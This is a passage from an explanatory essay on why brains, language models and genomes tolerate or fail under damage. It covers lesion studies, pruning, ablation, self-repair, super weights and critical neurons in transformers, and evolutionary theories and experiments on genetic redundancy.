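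Lesions also cut fibres that merely pass through the damaged area. In 1892 the neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who could write but could not read, even what he had just written. A stroke had damaged the man's left visual cortex and part of his corpus callosum, so visual information from his right hemisphere could not reach the intact language areas on the left. Broca's first patient may be a similar case. Dronkers and colleagues scanned his preserved brain in 2007 and found that the damage went much deeper than Broca had reported and included a major bundle of fibres. The effect of cutting connections can differ between species. Lashley reported that cuts between areas of a rat's cortex rarely had any detectable effect.

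Finally, doctors seldom know how well a patient performed before the damage. Suppose someone scores 100, the average, on a memory test after a stroke. The stroke may have had no effect, or the person may have scored 120 the week before. Lashley's retention experiment avoided this problem by testing each rat before its operation.

Estimates of how many dopamine neurons have been lost by the onset of Parkinson's disease are extrapolations, because pathologists can count the neurons only after death, usually many years after the first symptoms. Brain scans can follow living patients, but many measure the protein that takes dopamine back into nerve terminals. Surviving terminals may carry less of this protein to preserve scarce dopamine, in which case the scans would overestimate how many terminals have been lost.

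## Removing parts of artificial neural networks

A researcher can set a weight in an artificial network to zero, run the network on a text, then restore the weight and run it again. A doctor cannot undo damage to a patient's brain to see what it had changed. With the same weights, the network gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, so any larger change must come from the removal. The network also cannot recover between runs, because its weights stay fixed unless someone resumes training.

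McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the difficulties of finding causes in artificial networks are almost the reverse of the usual ones. Researchers know every connection, can make as many changes as they like and can read every unit at once, but they often have no idea what the units mean.

Even when researchers can remove a unit exactly, they must choose what value replaces its activation. If the activation normally stays close to 5, setting it to zero may give the rest of the network an input unlike any it had during training. Researchers therefore often substitute the unit's average activation or, in a method called resample ablation, its activation on an unrelated text.

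Most recent experiments use language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual design, the transformer, keeps a running total for each token, stored as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds to this total twice. First, an attention block, made up of several attention heads, brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token, and these scores determine the probabilities.

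Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

### Dropout and pruning

Pruning, the permanent removal of weights or larger parts of a network, began as a way to make networks smaller. In 1990, LeCun, Denker and Solla estimated how much each weight mattered in a network that read handwritten digits, and removed those that mattered least. The network kept a quarter of its original parameters and became slightly more accurate. In 2015, Han and colleagues removed about 89% of the weights of AlexNet, a network that classifies images, without losing accuracy. They retrained the network after removing the weights, so the remaining ones could partly compensate for the loss.

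Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to help networks perform better on new examples. For each training example, dropout silences each hidden unit with a fixed probability, often one half. Units therefore can't depend on particular other units, and training favours weights that work with many different subsets of the units. This suggested a simple explanation for robustness, that networks withstand the loss of units because they were trained with units missing.

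Language models can lose many of their weights without retraining. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites Jaiswal and colleagues' finding that pretrained transformers could lose 30 to 50 per cent of their weights, starting with the smallest. Beyond a certain point, performance collapsed quickly, so these models resemble the imaginary threshold network more than the additive one.

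Some attention heads are also dispensable. The attention weights that a head gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to attend to something. Many heads attend mostly to the marker that opens the text, which has no meaning. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that did this most. Removing 12.5 per cent of the 272 heads in Gemma-3-4B lowered its average accuracy on eight tests only from 64.8 to 64.1 per cent. When the team instead chose which parts to remove by the size of their weights, accuracy fell to 54.3 per cent.

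Losing these heads is harmless because they were doing little, so nothing had to take over their work. Yeast growing on glucose can lose its genes for using galactose for the same reason. The tests may also have missed some damage. When Llama-3.1-8B lost a quarter of its heads, its accuracy fell from 67.3 to 63.1 per cent, but its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

Whole layers can also be removed. Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models could lose up to half their layers, mostly late ones, and still answer multiple-choice questions almost as well after a little retraining. Removing more layers made accuracy drop abruptly to the level of guessing. Late layers are easier to remove partly because each one adds little compared with the total from earlier layers. The last layer is an exception. Earlier research had found that removing its feed-forward block could be catastrophic,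 so Sok and colleagues kept the last layer, as well as the first.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations within the selected groups raised the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, by only 2.9 per cent. The team chose which neurons to silence separately for each token, and a neuron that is nearly silent for one token may be very active for the next. The result therefore shows that a single prediction needs few neurons, but not that 92 per cent of them could be permanently deleted.

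### How a pruned model goes wrong

Permanent removal does much more damage, at least in a small model. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed attention heads or neurons from GPT-2, a 2019 model, without retraining it. They tested it on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads, some of which copy the correct name to the output.

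| Parts removed | Perplexity | Correct name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% of heads, by weight size | 23.4 | 51.4% |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 30% of neurons, by weight size | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 102.1 | 35.6% |
| 50% of neurons, by weight size | 262.3 | 33.7% |
| 70% of neurons, by weight size | 18,934 | 42.2% |

Guessing between the two names would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a model that is right only 17.7 per cent of the time systematically prefers the wrong name. All 26 heads remained, and those that copy names still did so, but they attended mainly to "John". Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the missing neurons had supplied the information that directs these heads to the right name.

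With more neurons removed, the model's accuracy on this task rose towards 50 per cent because both the correct and the misleading signals weakened, while its general ability to predict text collapsed. A single measure can therefore miss the damage. The model that was right 17.7 per cent of the time had lower perplexity than the one that had lost 30 per cent of its heads at random, although the latter was right twice as often.

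The experiment used one small model and one random seed. According to the description of the method, the neurons with the smallest weights were removed, but the explanation of the reversal assumes that those with the largest weights were. The reversal is clear in the data, but its cause is less certain.

### Later layers that offset a loss

McGrath and colleagues found that a language model can partly make up for a missing layer within a single prediction. Their model had 7 billion weights and completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. (He played baseball.)

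They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers can adjust. Later layers also use the ablated layer's output, so we would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

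The difference came from changes in later layers. For example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew severed heads. They also found late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score, but lowered it less when an ablation had already reduced it.

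In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If a layer normally adds 1.0 to the score, removing it lowers the score by only about 0.3. The repair is immediate, unlike the recovery of the mouse auditory cortex, which took up to three days. The weights stay the same, and the later layers compute something different because their input is different.

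Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break part of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on a smaller scale and in more varied text, ablating individual attention heads in models of several sizes and families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head improved the model's prediction.

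Some of the repair needs no response from any other head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If *R* is the old size divided by the new size, and *d* is the head's direct effect, which its ablation reduces to zero, then

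change in score = (*R* − 1) × old score − *R* × *d*.

Suppose that the correct token scores 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head shrinks the total enough to make *R* equal 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, which is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other part has done anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

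### Repair or released opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the parts that seem to compensate during self-repair are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the part that researchers later remove.

To see how this could look like repair, suppose that one neuron adds 3 to an answer's score, a second subtracts 1 in response to it, and everything else adds 4, for a total of 6. Removing the first neuron takes away 3, but the second then stops subtracting its 1, so the total falls to 4. The loss is 2 instead of 3, as if the network had repaired a third of the damage, but the second neuron only stopped offsetting the first and did not replace its contribution.

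Ahmad and colleagues tested this by asking four language models whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in only one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Llama-3-8B had only one. When the team replaced that neuron's normal activation with its activation on the paired statement, the combined margin in favour of the right answers fell from 7.8 to 3.7. Even that neuron was not strictly critical, since the model still favoured the right answer on average.

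Ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the part. The team instead changed the core neurons' signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no useful signal (λ = 0) to the signal of the opposite statement (λ = −1). They measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the verdict at each step. A backup waiting for a failure should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone. A part that opposes the core should ease off steadily, along a straight line:

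contribution = *a* + *g*λ.

For example, if *a* is 0.2 and *g* is −1.2, the part lowers the verdict by 1.0 in the intact model but raises it by 0.2 when the core carries no signal.

Straight lines fitted the results well. Lines fitted to only three steps also predicted the steps between them, accounting for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably to its strength, 52 by working against the core and 16 by reinforcing it. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response here, perhaps because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily make the total smaller.

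The evidence is good, but it comes from one task, in which the model has to produce a single word. The team had also chosen parts whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth. They found a similar pattern in GPT-2's circuit for choosing names, where seven of the ten heads they could test opposed the signal. The late feed-forward blocks that McGrath and colleagues studied seem to be another case. It is less clear whether released opposition explains why the later attention blocks contributed more to recalling a fact.

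If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is still compensation, because the remaining parts change their activity, but it is weak evidence that the network holds a second copy of what it lost. Opposition within the network limits how much any one part can change the network's answer, whether that part grows stronger or disappears.

### Collapse after three neurons

Other researchers have found language models that fail after losing very few neurons. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, for small sets of critical neurons. They added random noise to a model's input and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then silenced one more neuron at a time in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

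| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61 | 1,280 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |

The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged Llama models do worse than this because they give high probability to the wrong tokens. Gemma's perplexity is far higher still, but this reflects little further damage, since a model with perplexities this high has already lost all ability to predict text. The last two models in the table are badly damaged but still do much better than guessing.

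Performance can collapse suddenly as neurons are removed. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model for the capital of France and silenced its three critical neurons one after another. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74 per cent with one neuron silenced, 46 per cent with two, and 0.0005 per cent with all three, at which point more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher. The researchers attribute the collapse to the joint loss of the three neurons. But they silenced the neurons in a fixed order, so this sequence alone cannot rule out that losing the third would have been enough.

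Qin and colleagues also use "neuron" broadly. They count more than 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-weight model, whose feed-forward blocks would have only a few million hidden units. Most of the critical neurons belong to the final step of a feed-forward block, which adds the block's result to the running total. Silencing one of these neurons may remove a whole channel of the output.

### Super weights

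Removing a single weight can sometimes severely impair a neural network. Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that setting one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, raised the model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced its accuracy on several tests to the level of guessing. They called such weights super weights. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights did comparatively little harm.

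Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment by zeroing the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models they tested. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and the model's accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 61 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about as steeply, from 9.6 to 42,024, yet it still answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent before. Choosing the most likely of four given answers evidently requires much less of a model than producing text does.

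The team then tested five other models for which they had no published super weight positions. They removed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not equally important in every language model.

These findings need not conflict, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. A large weight that multiplies a small activation may do very little. Yu and colleagues found the super weights by looking for sudden spikes in activation and tracing them back to the weights responsible. Subramanian and colleagues used this method on OLMo-1B and found nine positions that produced the largest spikes in each of 1,000 texts.

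Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights of Llama-3.2-1B without effect, but Qin and colleagues made the instruction-tuned version of the same model collapse by silencing four neurons. The null result therefore does not show that the five models lack critical parts. Some of them may still have no single critical weight, since silencing a neuron can remove the contributions of many weights at once.

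It is unclear which weights Subramanian and colleagues removed from the two OLMo models in their replication. They describe these weights as the largest ones in one place and as the published ones in another. If both descriptions are true, the largest weights in those models are also the critical ones.

### What makes one weight so important

The explanation involves massive activations. In a few tokens, often including the first, a few numbers in the running total become hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens. One or two early feed-forward blocks, which contain some exceptionally large weights, add these values. Because each later block only adds to the total, the values persist through most of the network. Near the end, another block or two cancels them by adding equally large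 values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the values appear at the fourth block and disappear at the 62nd.

These spikes affect everything in between because each block first rescales the total to a standard size. Suppose a token's total consists of 4,096 numbers of size 1, which is already the standard size. If an early block raises one of them to 1,000, the rescaling divides every number by about 15.7. The spike becomes about 64, and the others shrink to about 0.064. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same input whatever the original token was. Sun and colleagues describe this near-constant input as an implicit parameter, like an extra set of weights that the network creates each time it runs.

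Setting the weight behind the spike to zero makes the other 4,095 numbers about 16 times larger in every later block. Idle attention heads also often focus on the spike's token, whose constant input makes it easy to find. Without the spike, those heads would presumably spread their attention over ordinary words and add irrelevant information to the total. This one early change therefore disturbs dozens of blocks that are themselves intact.

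Yu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by removing the super weight and then restoring the massive activation by hand. This recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so losing the activation accounts for much of the harm, but not all of it. The activation may also explain why many of Qin and colleagues' neurons are critical, since those neurons are concentrated in the same part of the feed-forward blocks. However, Qin and colleagues say they ruled out the possibility that these neurons simply had outlying values.

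A super weight does not seem to store much knowledge. Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve OLMo-1B on the science test by training only its largest weights (up to 8,192 of them), which they treated as super weights. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but it rose from 61 to 64 per cent when they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers. Similarly, the finches normally needed input from the brain region Nif to sing, but their song was stored elsewhere.

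This kind of fragility may also be avoidable. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how a model rescales its total, and the altered models predicted text as well as before. They did not test whether these models still have critical weights, but massive activations are the main known reason that models have such weights.

### Random damage and chosen damage

Pruning and super-weight experiments give opposite impressions partly because researchers used different methods to choose which parts to remove. Suppose five of a model's 7 billion weights are critical. Removing one weight at random would hit a critical one less than once in a billion attempts. Even removing a random 1 per cent of the weights, or 70 million, would miss all five 95 per cent of the time.

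If someone removed 30 per cent at random, however, the chance of hitting at least one would be 83 per cent. Models can survive losing that many weights when researchers remove the smallest ones, and the weights behind massive activations are usually large. The figure of 30 to 50 per cent therefore measures how many weights a model can lose if someone chooses them well. Sok and colleagues' results for attention heads also depend on careful choice.

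Searches like Qin and colleagues' have the opposite bias, because they stop when they find something that breaks the model. They can show that a critical part exists, but not how common such parts are. A randomly chosen weight in these language models is almost never critical, but the networks do have single points of failure.

The collapses also count against Premise 2 as a general rule. A language model's predictions depend on billions of weights, but many of those weights function correctly only if one early block supplies the right input. The same kind of shared bottleneck defeats the protection in von Neumann's voting machines.

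### Does each neuron have one job?

For years, language models seemed to be good examples of distributed encoding, in which each function depends on many neurons and each neuron contributes to many functions. Anthropic (2023) described many artificial neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron.

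Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a misreading. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a separate "pole". He estimated that about 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

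Cammarata thinks that many of the jobs that seem unrelated in a trained neuron grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also found that in image networks with fewer neurons, each neuron covered a broader category rather than several unrelated things. For example, a neuron might detect all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

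The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on definitions. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and notes that the number changes with how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the difference between the two figures must come from better tools and different criteria.

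*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the Gospel of John. Although the topics seem unrelated, the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

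Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, likewise report that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features that researchers had extracted by training a second network to untangle the neurons.

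These results weaken the claim that each part contributes to many functions, but they largely don't affect the claim that each function depends on many parts. Premise 1 requires only the second claim, so it still holds even if Cammarata is right. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so its storage is distributed but still readable. Like the fifty face neurons in the earlier example, each can be specialised without being critical.

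A prediction can involve a very large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep active for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed roughly 290,000 per token, about twenty times the 14,000 needed by the smallest.

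The number of neurons involved is a poor guide to how much losing the most influential one would impair the model, because neurons can contribute very unevenly. The Llama neuron, for example, accounted for half of a true-or-false verdict. If all 290,000 neurons contributed about equally, losing any one of them would make almost no difference.

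## Evolutionary evidence on why genomes tolerate gene loss

Most yeast genes can be deleted individually without killing the cell. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, distinguish three explanations for this kind of tolerance. Natural selection may have favoured it directly, because parents who tolerate mutations produce fewer defective offspring. It may be a by-product of tolerance to other disturbances, such as heat, hunger and random fluctuations in protein levels. Or it may be intrinsic to complex networks, so that any network that works withstands many mutations, whether or not selection favoured that.

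Three founders of population genetics similarly disagreed around 1930 about why one working copy of a gene is often enough. Ronald Fisher thought selection had favoured genes that hide the effects of a broken copy. J. B. S. Haldane thought cells make extra enzyme for unusual conditions, so half the amount is enough in ordinary ones. Sewall Wright thought the chemistry of enzymes explained it, an idea that Kacser and Burns later developed into the pathway calculation described earlier. Fisher's critics objected that the advantage he relied on would be tiny, and the same objection applies to backup genes.

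### What a backup gene is worth

A gene that does nothing except back up another gene helps only when the main copy has failed. Suppose that mutation disables a share *u* of main copies per generation, and that a broken copy costs its carrier a share *s* of its offspring. Broken copies then settle at a frequency of *u*/*s*, as in the earlier calculation for harmful human variants. A perfect backup saves each carrier *s*, so its average advantage is

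(*u*/*s*) × *s* = *u*.

The benefit of a backup gene doesn't depend on how harmful it is to lose the main gene, because a worse mutation does more harm to each carrier but selection leaves fewer carriers. If the main gene fails once in 100,000 to a million copies per generation, the backup raises fitness by only one part in 100,000 to a million.

Under the earlier 1/*N* rule, selection in a population of 10,000 outweighs chance only if an advantage exceeds one part in 10,000. The backup's advantage is 10 to 100 times smaller than that, so the backup spreads or disappears by chance. In a population of 100 million microbes, the threshold is one part in 100 million, and the backup's advantage is 100 to 1,000 times larger. Selection could therefore favour a single backup in a microbe, but hardly in an animal with a small population. Even in the microbe, the benefit would be cancelled if maintaining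 the backup reduced fitness by one part in 100,000.

Selection more easily favours genes that protect many others at once. A protein that helps others fold might mask failures in 1,000 genes. If each of those genes fails once in 100,000 copies, the gene for that protein raises fitness by up to 1 per cent, enough for selection to favour it even in a population of a few hundred.

### How a spare can persist

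Mutation also breaks backup genes. In 1997, Martin Nowak and colleagues analysed how two genes with the same function could both persist. Suppose that an organism has one copy of each gene and dies only if both are broken, and that sex mixes the genes in every generation. Each death then removes one broken copy of each gene. If mutation breaks both genes equally often, deaths can remove broken copies as fast as mutation creates them, but nothing holds the broken copies of either gene at a particular frequency. The broken copies of one gene can therefore spread by chance until no working copies of it remain.

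A redundant gene copy may take a very long time to disappear. Without selection, a broken version takes over about once every 1/*u* generations, where *u* is the rate of mutations that break the gene, or once every 100,000 to a million generations. Some of the redundancy in today's genomes could therefore be left over from duplications and slowly disappearing. Wagner (1997), in *Redundant Gene Functions and Natural Selection*, argues that selection substantially slows this decay even in small populations.

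Nowak and colleagues also found three situations in which redundancy is stable. *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) reviews models of this kind. In one situation, the main gene does the job slightly better than its backup but mutates more often. Individuals with both genes broken die, and each death removes a broken main copy and a broken backup. Broken backups are rarer, so these deaths can't remove all the broken main copies. Selection removes the rest because their carriers have to rely on the inferior backup, so both genes persist.

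Selection can preserve a backup gene because the gene also has a function of its own. The backup ability persists if mutations rarely destroy it without also damaging that function.

The third situation involves accidents in development. Suppose that an intact main gene fails in one individual in 10,000, and that the failure is fatal without a backup. A working backup then saves one individual in 10,000. If mutation breaks one in 100,000 copies of the backup, broken backups settle at a frequency of 10 per cent instead of spreading through the whole population. This is a version of the by-product explanation, because selection preserves the backup for its protection against accidents rather than mutations.

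A redundant part may also become necessary over time. Frank (2017), in *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?*, considers a trait that depends on the average effect of several regulatory factors. Adding a factor makes each of the others matter less, so selection against mutations in them weakens and they deteriorate. Removing the added factor would then expose the damage. A genome could keep adding protective parts this way and end up needing all of them.

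### Small populations, large populations and high mutation rates

Assuming that maintaining redundancy reduces fitness, Krakauer and Plotkin found in 2002 that small populations evolve redundancy, while large ones evolve "antiredundancy", mechanisms that make mutations more harmful and so remove mutants faster. The 1/*N* rule suggests the opposite, that large populations should have the most redundancy.

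De Visser and colleagues explain that chance lets harmful mutations build up in a small population, so a gene that hides them brings a larger benefit. In a population of 1,000, for example, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.05 per cent is below the 0.1 per cent threshold for effective selection, so it can spread to everyone. If ten such mutations spread, a gene that hides all ten raises fitness by about 0.5 per cent, enough for selection to favour it. The backup calculation assumes that selection keeps broken copies rare, which is not true of mutations this mild.

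Krakauer, in *Robustness in Biological Systems*, gives programmed cell death as an example of antiredundancy. A damaged cell kills itself, and healthy neighbours divide to replace it. This works only where replacements are available, and nerve cells make factors that strongly inhibit programmed cell death.

In *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate* (2007), Elena, Wilke and colleagues tested these predictions with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. After 10,000 generations in 160 populations, programs tended to tolerate mutations better where the mutation rate was high and worse where the population was large. Part of the effect of population size was indirect, because fitter programs tended to be less tolerant.

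Two hypothetical types of organism illustrate the effect of mutation rate. One reproduces at a rate of 1.0 but loses 4 per cent of its offspring to mutation, while the other tolerates mutations better, reproducing at 0.9 and losing 1 per cent. After these losses, the faster type has the higher rate, 0.96 against 0.89. If the mutation rate is ten times higher, the losses become 40 and 10 per cent, and the tolerant type has the advantage, 0.81 against 0.60. Direct selection can therefore produce tolerance when mutations are frequent enough, much as dropout favours networks that can work with units missing.

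Experiments on living cells have not shown the same trend. In 2001, Elena and Lenski found that 12 inserted mutations were no less harmful to *E. coli* that had evolved in the laboratory for 10,000 generations than to its ancestor. In *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, Johnson and Desai (2022) disrupted 91 places in the genomes of yeast sampled over 8,000 to 10,000 generations of evolution. In rich medium at 30°C, the disruptions became more harmful on average as the yeast adapted. In a different medium at 37°C, their effects did not change consistently.

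These results are only weak evidence against direct selection, because the yeast was still adapting. De Visser and colleagues expect selection for tolerance to matter mainly once a population has stopped improving. The results count more against the intrinsic explanation, because the yeast evolved to grow better without becoming more tolerant of mutation.

### The same genes against heat, noise and mutation

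Environmental disturbances are much larger than mutational ones. De Visser and colleagues cite estimates that one generation's new mutations add only 0.1 to 1 per cent as much variation to a trait as the environment does. A mechanism that protected equally well against both would therefore get nearly all its advantage from protecting against environmental disturbances.

Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, tested whether the same genes protect yeast against environmental change, mutation, and random variation between cells. He compared three measurements for more than 4,000 yeast strains, each missing one nonessential gene: the number of conditions in which the strain grew poorly, the share of second mutations that made it sick or killed it, and how much its genetically identical cells varied in shape. Strains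 that were sensitive to many conditions also tended to be sensitive to many second mutations, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Both kinds of sensitivity correlated with variation in shape, mostly at about 0.2.

A correlation of 0.39 is stronger evidence than it sounds, because experimental error probably hides much of the relationship. Even two large data sets that both measured sensitivity to second mutations had a correlation of only 0.41. Drugs can act like gene deletions by blocking proteins, but they don't account for the whole correlation, which was still 0.34 when Lehner left out the drug experiments.

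Lehner infers that tolerance of mutation often evolves as a by-product. The overlap makes this possible but doesn't prove it, since a cell weakened by the loss of an important gene might simply cope worse with everything. He also counted only second mutations that were more harmful when combined with the first. Deleting a gene can also make other losses less harmful, as the positive interactions in the yeast map show, so his count can't establish whether a gene reduces the effects of mutations overall.

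Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis*, tested this for *HTZ1*, a gene that affects how yeast packages its DNA. They started with 79 yeast lines that had each grown for about 2,000 generations. Each line had been reduced to a single cell about every 20 generations, which let mutations accumulate with little interference from selection. The team then deleted *HTZ1* from a copy of each line and measured the cells' shapes.

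Without *HTZ1*, genetically identical cells varied more on all 33 measures of shape, so the gene protects against noise. If it also protected against mutations, the lines should have differed more from one another without it. Differences between lines changed clearly on only nine measures, increasing on four and decreasing on five. *HTZ1* changed which mutations had visible effects, but not how large those effects were overall.

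Altering a gene can reveal hidden inherited differences even if the normal version hides no more mutations than the altered one. This undermines a common argument for genetic buffering. Impairing Hsp90, the folding protein mentioned earlier, reveals such differences in flies, which is often taken as evidence that Hsp90 normally suppresses the effects of mutations. Suppose, however, that there are 100 possible mutations, and that a normal gene hides numbers 1 to 60 while an altered version hides numbers 41 to 100. Selection removes the visible mutations, so a normal population accumulates only numbers 1 to 60. Switching to the altered version then reveals numbers 1 to 40, even though both versions hide 60 mutations.

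*Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* reports a similar result to that for *HTZ1*. When a drug inhibited Hsp90 in yeast lines with accumulated mutations, differences between the lines did not clearly increase on any of 29 measures, and they decreased on seven. Protection against noise or heat therefore does not always extend to new mutations, even for two of the most promising candidates. However, both experiments measured cell shape, and the results might differ for survival after losing a gene.

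Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal studied very small genomes in *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* (2011). Most came from organisms that live inside other organisms' cells, where conditions are predictable. These genomes had lost duplicate genes but tended to keep at least one member of each protein family. We would expect this if duplicates are worth keeping because conditions vary. The loss of duplicates may also help explain why most genes are essential in the parasite *Mycoplasma genitalium*.

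*Essential Genes Embody Increased Mutational Robustness* (Cohen, Oberhardt and colleagues, 2016) estimated that, in both *E. coli* and yeast, the proteins of essential genes would withstand random single-letter mutations in their genes better than other proteins would. Direct selection does not obviously predict this, because the severity of a loss cancels out of the backup calculation. Cells also make mistakes when they build proteins from intact genes, and selection for proteins that withstand those mistakes could produce the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues leave the cause open.

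### Simulated gene networks

Most evidence for intrinsic tolerance comes from simulations. In a model that Andreas Wagner developed in the 1990s, each gene is on (+1) or off (−1), and a weight *w*ᵢⱼ gives the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*. At each step, every gene takes the sign of its total input:

new *S*ᵢ = sign(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*S*ⱼ),

where *S* is a gene's state. Hopfield's network uses almost the same rule, but here mutation and selection set the weights. A network survives if its genes settle into a steady pattern. If two genes each switch the other on, for example, they stay on. If A switches B on but B switches A off, they cycle forever, and the network dies.

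Mutations that change the strength of a weight often have no effect, because only the sign of the total matters. In the pair of genes that stay on, reducing a weight from 1 to 0.3 changes nothing. Siegal and Bergman reported in 2002 that populations of such networks became more tolerant of mutation even when selection only required each network to settle into any stable pattern. De Visser and colleagues count this as intrinsic tolerance, but say it is an open question whether stable networks are generally tolerant.

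Direct selection can be hard to rule out in these simulations. Suppose one offspring in ten carries a mutation, and half of those mutants fail to settle if the parent network is fragile but only a fifth if it is tolerant. The tolerant network then has an advantage of about 3 per cent per generation, at least 3,000 times that of the backup gene. Simulations with frequent mutations are therefore weak evidence about cells in which mutations are rare.

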